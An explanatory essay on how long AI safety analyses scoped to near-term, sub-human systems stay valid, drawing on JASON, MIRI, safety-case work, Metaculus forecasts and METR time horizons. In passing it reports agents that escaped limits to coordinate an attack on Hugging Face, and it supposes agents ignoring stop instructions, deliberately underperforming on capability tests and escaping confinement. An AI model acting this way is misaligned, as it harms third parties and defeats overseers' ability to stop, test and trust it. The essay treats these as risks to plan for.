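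In the 2022 AXRP interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, the AI researcher explains why narrow training may not produce such a system. In a narrow domain, a system can get by on many memorised rules of thumb. Over long periods, in varied environments or with little data, it needs to get more out of what it knows. For example, a system trying to hide its mistakes from inspectors might not find out for months whether it had succeeded, and each inspection could be different. Its developers could not easily give it millions of examples, as they could with chess positions.

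This is a good reason to think that loss of control requires integration and choice, but it doesn't show that AGI is required. Planning learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones, so a system that can plan a day's work might also be able to plan weeks of work while remaining worse than people at many other things.

Loss of control also does not require a system to choose its own ultimate goal. Suppose a user tells an agent to finish a report by morning, then changes her mind and tells it to stop. An agent that carries on is still pursuing the goal she gave it and has ignored only her later instruction. MIRI's argument depends on this kind of persistence, so the lack of evidence that current agents can choose their own goals is little reassurance.

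Developers can try to train agents to stop when told. MIRI doubts that this would last, because training changes how a system behaves without reliably controlling which goals it acquires. A system might obey only while obedience is useful to it. That possibility is hard to rule out, but its probability is hard to estimate. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene, which is much more confident than the argument about obstacles can justify by itself.

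*Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, an online essay, argues that systems short of superintelligence may cause a catastrophe sooner. By "weak AGI" it means a general system that can't yet outsmart humanity, so these systems are not weak AI under the working definition. The essay measures danger by a system's intelligence, meaning how good it is at achieving goals, and its purposefulness, meaning how consistently it pursues them, either within one conversation or across all its running copies. A brilliant system whose copies do whatever each user asks would have low purposefulness, and people could use some copies to guard against others.

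According to the essay, a system becomes dangerous when it has a lasting goal, can get away with forbidden actions, and knows how to build a better version of itself that keeps the same goal. The essay calls these conditions both necessary and sufficient, but it also describes a less capable system that could bribe people into starting a nuclear war without improving itself. One reader objected that an assistant might improve itself without first ensuring that its goals would survive. The essay contains no experiments, and its conditions are more useful as warning signs than as a forecast.

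Greater ability doesn't always bring power. AI Impacts, a research project, discusses the "second species" argument that AGI would be dangerous because it would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. One objection is that calculators are better than people at arithmetic but have no power over them. Another is that humans may dominate other animals because they share and store knowledge, not because each person is so clever. The calculator example supports the view that narrow skill isn't enough for loss of control. But if power comes from shared knowledge, a large group of AI systems might gain power that none of them could gain alone.

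Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) that roughly 700 agents attacked the company and about 1,200 exchanged messages on the board.

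These agents acted together outside the limits people had set, though nobody had established that they were AGI. OpenAI had given them their ultimate goal, which was to beat its tests. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, and OpenAI could still slow some of its research and strengthen its monitoring afterwards, which would have been impossible if people had lost control completely.

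Supporters of MIRI's position can fairly point out that these agents ran on broad models that could plan and communicate, and that no number of chess engines would have done the same. Opponents can fairly reply that the agents got this far without having been shown to match people at most cognitive tasks. Analysts can safely leave out loss of control for a chess engine, because it can't act on anything outside the game, but they can't safely leave it out for an agent just because the agent falls short of AGI.

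The incident also makes it harder to judge danger by comparing one system with one person. MIRI thinks an AI's resistance to interference may be only a nuisance while it is less intelligent than people. That is more plausible for a single agent than for 700 that share what they learn. An engineer watching them might be unable to follow what they were doing together, or to stop it in time, even if each agent were less capable than she was.

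## How long a limit to near-term, sub-human systems stays valid

A safety analysis of a chess engine can leave out loss of control permanently, but an analysis of a general-purpose agent can leave it out only while the agent lacks certain abilities. Developers keep adding abilities, yet many published analyses still limit their scope, meaning the systems and period they cover, to "current", "near-term" or "narrow" AI, and a limit of this kind eventually stops being valid.

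### The case for a limited scope, and the case against

Researchers can study AI systems below the level of AGI because those systems already exist. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) proposed a way to rate the risks of such systems. They drew on a public database of 92 incidents and counted eight that involved some malicious intent, a count nobody could make for AGI.

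Events can also show that a claim about existing systems is wrong, but nobody can correct an estimate about superintelligence this way until someone builds it. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner under hostile control could do a few hundred dollars' worth of damage. After they wrote this, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. Williams and Yampolskiy then added a footnote admitting that the harm exceeded what they had thought possible.

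A limited scope also keeps out speculation, which has a bad record. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) quotes the US National Academies as saying that experts of all kinds have nearly always been wrong about the long-run consequences of new technology. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool this year would learn little from a chapter on superintelligence. But if experts are bad at long-range forecasts, they may also be wrong that AGI is too far off to matter, a forecast many papers use to justify a limited scope.

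The main argument against a limited scope is that it can expire without anyone noticing. A sentence such as "current systems cannot plan long projects" may be true when published, but for someone who reads it three years later, "current" refers to different systems. Such a sentence can go out of date much sooner than that. For example, the best like-for-like score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months.

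Readers may also assume that a risk is small because an analysis leaves it out. If an analyst omits loss of control, a busy official may conclude that experts looked into it and found no problem, even though the analyst has said nothing about how likely it is. The weak systems within the scope can also cause harm, since people can misuse a specialised tool or trust it too much.

### What JASON told the Pentagon

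Both problems affected JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The Department of Defense had asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, whether the science of general intelligence had made the necessary breakthroughs. JASON answered that in general it had not, because AI was still advancing one domain at a time. It advised the department to keep its spending on AGI research "modest", since AGI was not then a rapidly advancing field.

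This advice relied on three premises. The first, that progress came one domain at a time, was reasonable in 2017 but no longer held by 2023. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit, reported that the same kind of model could write code, pass university exams, translate between languages and direct robots, with varying reliability.

The second premise was that the technology behind the boom, deep neural networks trained on large amounts of data, might affect AGI only modestly. This was JASON's biggest mistake, because large language models came from that same technology. JASON had identified the important technology but misjudged how general its results would be. The UK government describes the progress of large language models as a continuation of the deep-learning trend that began in 2012.

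JASON took the third premise from a panel of AI researchers, who had found that no machine had self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to have them soon. The premise may still hold, because OpenAI had set the ultimate goal for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But it offers little protection, since an agent can do great harm while pursuing someone else's goal.

JASON also noticed a problem with using AGI as a boundary, which is that each success in AI shifts the line between existing AI and hoped-for AGI. It mentioned Go, which people had long thought would require general intelligence. If people redefine AGI whenever a machine achieves something that used to count as AGI, an analysis that excludes AGI will never seem out of date.

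JASON recommended that the department employ people to track the fastest-moving areas of AI, and those people might have noticed the change. But none of its six recommendations includes a date for reconsidering the advice on AGI, or a result that should prompt a review.

News coverage quickly lost JASON's qualification. JASON had written that, to most computer scientists, claims of an existential threat seemed "at best uninformed", because those claims did not fit the research then advancing fastest. Motherboard, a technology news site, ran the headline *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, which turned a statement about the research of 2017 into a prediction with no end date. The Federation of American Scientists kept JASON's distinction between AI and AGI, but its summary added that sentient machines may always remain fictional. JASON was partly responsible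 for the confusion, since it used a word as strong as "uninformed" about a risk it had mostly set aside.

A short scope statement can also fail by defining narrow AI too broadly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019) said in slides that its study would address "Narrow AI not General AI", and defined narrow AI as computer systems that augment human intelligence by doing tasks such as perceiving, learning, abstracting, reasoning and acting. That definition doesn't limit how many kinds of task a system can do, so a leading agent of 2026 would count as narrow, and a reader who relied on the definition would apply the study to the systems the laboratory meant to exclude.

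### Three later scope statements

The UK government's paper set its limit in the opposite direction. It covered general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced models of 2023, and left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the image generator DALL·E 3. This was a reasonable way to keep a summit focused, but the boundary was already unclear because, as the paper noted, narrow and general models could work together. For example, an agent that uses AlphaFold to design a protein is within the paper's scope, even though much of its skill comes from a system the paper left out.

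The paper's account of what agents could not do has quickly become outdated. In 2023, agents failed at most tasks because they got stuck in loops, could not correct themselves or made mistakes at crucial steps, and models were less reliable when a task needed long-term planning. METR has since tracked this weakness by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. At a 50% success rate, METR put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long.

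The UK government had prepared its readers for this better than JASON did. Its paper listed developments that might remove each limitation, so someone rereading it in 2025 would have known what to check. For long tasks, these developments included better memory, more training data from long projects, and better software to help agents spot their own errors.

Cuéllar and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and policymakers, set AGI aside in December 2024 because they were writing about the effects of current and near-term AI. They said one AI system could write a bedtime story about your children and another could beat anyone at Go, but no single system could do both, and each was practically useless outside its specialty.

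The claim about lanes was already wrong, because the models that wrote bedtime stories could also write code and translate letters. Whether any single system can now both write a bedtime story and play Go depends on what counts as part of the system. An agent that can install and run software could presumably write the story and then play Go through a free Go program. Some people would call this one system with two skills, while others would say it resembles the phone with a router, except that the router is much more capable.

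Much of the paper's advice does not depend on this premise. Testing medical AI in randomised trials and monitoring it after release would be sensible however general the system was. Other advice depends on the premise more. The group favours AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, partly because workers can then step in when the AI goes wrong, but they can do this only while they can tell that it has gone wrong. The group also expected progress to continue or speed up, so it had reason to think that the premise would stop holding, but the sentence that sets AGI aside gives no length for "near-term".

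Three years earlier, Williams and Yampolskiy had planned for systems beyond their scope. They rated AI from level 0 to level 3 on its autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its potential to escape confinement and how easily people could mistake it for a human. The robot vacuum cleaner scored 0 on all four, while level 3 was for AGI. If any rating reached level 2, they recommended treating the AI as a weak human adversary when planning cybersecurity. If any rating reached level 3, or might reach it, they recommended cutting the system off from other networks and consulting safety experts.

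They also assumed that existing AI either did not try to break out of its simulations or was unable to. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test contradicts this. The analysis is still useful because it includes instructions for that situation. Its weakness is that the levels are matters of judgement. Level 3 for escape requires the ability and drive to get through "most" security measures, and a developer who would have to disconnect an expensive system has a reason to say it has not got through enough of them.

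| Scope statement | What it leaves out | What it assumed about AI at the time | Does that hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON (2017) | AGI, for the most part | Progress comes one domain at a time | No |
| Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) | AGI, except as a warning level | AI cannot break out of its test environment | No |
| UK government (2023) | Narrow systems | Agents fail at most tasks, and long ones are especially hard | No, for many tasks that take hours |
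| Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) | AGI | No single system can write a story and win at Go | Depends on whether tools count |

### The inability argument, step by step

Most of these analyses leave out the most serious dangers because existing systems cannot cause them. This is an inability argument, and in *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain what a developer must show to make one properly. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting during a particular period, which they call the deployment window.

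Suppose the worry is that an AI system could earn money online and copy itself from computer to computer until it had a lot of resources. The argument has six steps:

1. A red team, meaning people who look for ways to make the system do harm, lists the strategies that the system or its users could follow if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team designs safe "proxy tasks" that any system capable of those strategies should be able to do. One example is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs.
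3. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks, even after extra training on demonstrations of people doing them.
4. The developer shows that this kind of training would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
5. The developer shows that the system will go on failing throughout the deployment window, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The developer shows that the red team is roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as real attackers and the system itself.

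Failing a proxy task is reassuring only if every harmful strategy requires the ability the task tests. A system that cannot open a Mechanical Turk account might still make money by trading or fraud. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will miss some strategies, so the sixth step requires only that the team be good enough.

The third and fourth steps fail if tests understate what the system can do. The system might need a better prompt to show an ability, or it might do the task by a method unlike the one in the demonstrations. The training might include too few demonstrations or just not work well. A more advanced system could also deliberately underperform. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers did not yet understand well when training on demonstrations reliably revealed an ability. The UK government reported that researchers and users often found abilities that testing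 before release had missed.

An imperfect test also becomes less reassuring as systems improve. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability in 20% of the systems that have it, and never detects one that isn't there. If 10% of systems in one generation have the ability, a system that tests clean has a 2.2% chance of having it. If half the systems in the next generation have it, the chance after the same clean result is 16.7%. A system with the ability might never use it, but a developer who relies on that is no longer making an inability argument.

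The fifth step is a forecast, and a limited scope usually stops being valid here. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that can't help develop a biological weapon when it is released, but later works out the missing steps by learning from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. A model can also become more capable without changing at all if someone writes better software around it. If a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can train it further and the developer can't withdraw it.

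A margin of safety helps with all of these problems. Developers can test easier versions of a dangerous task as well as the full one. If a system fails even the easiest version, a modest improvement in prompts or software probably won't make it dangerous. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a very large margin, and Clymer and colleagues think it unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They also want regulators to reassess a system before extending its deployment window, much as regulators in other industries do before renewing a certification.

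An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause harm, so it fails once the system has that capability. The developer then has to argue either that restrictions would stop the system from causing harm, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, or that it reliably would not cause harm even though it could, which they call a trustworthiness argument. They rate inability arguments as weak for very powerful AI because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

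The chess engine is different because its design makes it unable to commit fraud, so nobody needs to test whether training could teach it to. If someone connects it to a general-purpose agent, the argument still holds for the engine but doesn't cover the combination. "Narrow" can therefore describe a lasting limit, unlike the temporary one implied by "not yet able".

### Different thresholds, different dates

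An analyst who excludes AGI might estimate how long that scope will last from forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but these depend heavily on how AGI is defined. The forecasting site Metaculus has two similarly titled questions, one about the first "weakly general AI system" and one about the first "general AI system". "Weakly general" means general by a fairly undemanding standard, so such a system would not be weak AI under the working definition.

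A user called Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the easier question. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person should find easy:

- The system reliably passes a Turing test, in which it has to pass for human in conversation, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
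- It scores at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common-sense understanding of language.
- It does as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

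Our World in Data (2023) gives the same criteria under the question's present title, which no longer refers to the system as an "artificial general intelligence".

Metaculus also requires a single unified system, which should be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress while it plays the game. This requirement is meant to rule out a set of specialised programs joined together, like the phone with three apps. According to *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay on a personal website, AI had met the question "in spirit" by 2020 with the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program Agent57, and the question stayed open because of the video game and the demand for one system. But GPT-3 and Agent57 were separate programs, which the rule excludes.

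A developer could exploit a loophole in the rule, though, by training one network on these four tasks and on explaining its answers. The network would be a unified system but might be no good at anything else.

The question about the first general AI system also requires a single unified system but sets much harder tasks. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus criteria, at least some humans must be able to complete all the tasks, whereas a typical graduate should find the weaker question's tasks easy. Its Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio files, and uses judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also have general robotic abilities, including assembling a complicated model car.

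Four copies of Metaculus' forecasts show how much the threshold matters:

| Date of copy | First weakly general AI | First general AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

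On 26 July 2026, the forecast dates for weakly general AI and general AI were just over four years apart. Both questions had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters on the same site, so their different criteria probably explain most of the gap. In the October copy, the date for weakly general AI was about a year earlier than in July, and the date for general AI was nearly two years earlier. A scope statement that took its expiry date from the July forecasts would have needed revising within about three months. The October forecast for general AI ranged from March 2028 to October 2036, which is too wide to plan a review around.

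Forecasts from separate questions can also be hard to reconcile. In the October copy, forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the September 2027 forecast for weakly general AI gives January 2030, which is, oddly, ten months before the forecast for the first general AI system. One explanation is that only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence. Another is that an AI could surpass people at thinking before it could build a model car.

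Expert surveys tend to give later dates and use different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 and defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expected it in 2047.

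That assumption makes the date look earlier than it is. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. A typical expert would therefore give it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, since half of the 80% falls before that year. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Metaculus cites an older survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth didn't expect it until 2100 or later. These surveys asked different people about different thresholds, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from the definitions. The two Metaculus questions are better evidence of how much the definitions matter.

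METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions and effects, lists some definitions of AGI that don't mention ability, including one based on $100 billion in profits and another based on 10% growth in the world economy. METR defines AGI as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on difficult projects lasting months. It adds that systems short of AGI could pose the same kinds of risk to a lesser degree. An analyst therefore can't tell from a forecast of when AGI will arrive how long it is safe to consider only near-term, sub-human systems, because the dangers this limit excludes may arrive before AGI does.

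### Working out an expiry date

It is easier to estimate when a scope will expire if its limit is a measurable ability. Suppose an analysis covers only AI systems that cannot complete 24-hour tasks 80% of the time. If the time horizon grows steadily, the number of months until it reaches the limit is

months = d × log₂(L / H)

Here L is the limit, H is the starting horizon and d is the number of months the horizon takes to double. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon on METR's scale in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. To reach 24 hours, it would have to grow by a factor of 7.74, or 2.95 doublings.

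The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. A slower estimate of 6.8 months is close to the average from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found a shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

| Doubling time | Horizon it comes from | Months until the limit | Scope expires |
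|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 50% success | 8.6 | Early 2027 |
| 4.2 months | 80% success | 12.4 | Mid-2027 |
| 6.8 months | 50% success | 20.1 | Early 2028 |

The middle row is the best match, because its doubling time and its starting point use the same success rate. The other two rows apply growth rates for 50% horizons to an 80% horizon, which may grow at a different rate. METR also revised its method in March 2026, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the 89-day doubling time may be slightly too short. Even so, a scope that seems generous in May 2026 will probably stay valid for between nine months and two years.

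An error in the starting point matters much less than an error in the growth rate. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, the scope would expire only about six weeks later if the true horizon in May 2026 was 20% shorter than measured, and 4.2 months earlier if it was twice as long.

Measurement is a bigger problem, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, the 80% horizon would pass 16 hours after about ten months, roughly two and a half months before it reached 24. During that gap, nobody could use METR's tests to tell whether the scope still held. The calculation also assumes that METR's tasks resemble those the analysis covers and that progress continues at the same rate.

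The success rate needs as much thought as the length of the task. A company that wants an agent to do its accounts might reasonably care about 80% reliability. Someone planning a cyberattack may need only one success, and an agent with a 50% success rate has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries. At a 50% success rate, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours in May 2026. A scope written then with a 24-hour limit at that rate would have been less than one doubling of that horizon from expiring.

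### What a sound scope statement contains

A scope statement should name the abilities it excludes. "Systems below AGI" does not name them clearly, because people disagree about what AGI is and keep changing their minds. "Agents that cannot complete 24-hour software tasks 80% of the time" is narrower but much easier to check. The author should also state that the analysis has not assessed systems with the excluded abilities, so that nobody mistakes the omission for a finding that those systems are safe.

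It also needs the date when the author last checked what systems could do and the date when someone should check again. The second date should be based on an estimate like the one above, with some allowance for error. For the 24-hour scope, a review every three months would be sensible, while one every five years would be useless.

The statement should then describe the tests, including which model took them, what tools and software it had, how many tries it got and how hard the testers worked to bring out its best performance. A result means little without these details. The tests should include easier versions of the task, because a system that fails only the hardest version may be close to the limit.

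Finally, the author should say in advance what result would void the analysis, and set it below the limit. For the 24-hour scope, an 80% horizon of 12 hours would be a good choice. METR can still measure 12 hours with some confidence, and at a doubling time of 4.2 months the horizon would reach it in about January 2027. That would leave four months to revise the analysis before systems reached 24 hours. Some events, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment, should void the analysis whatever the test scores are.

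Someone also has to watch for these results. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors continuously check whether a safety case still holds and revoke the system's certification if new evidence undermines the case. A research paper has no auditor, and its authors may have moved on to other work by the time it expires. A government department that relies on a paper could assign a staff member to check the tests on the review date, with the authority to withdraw any advice that depends on the paper.
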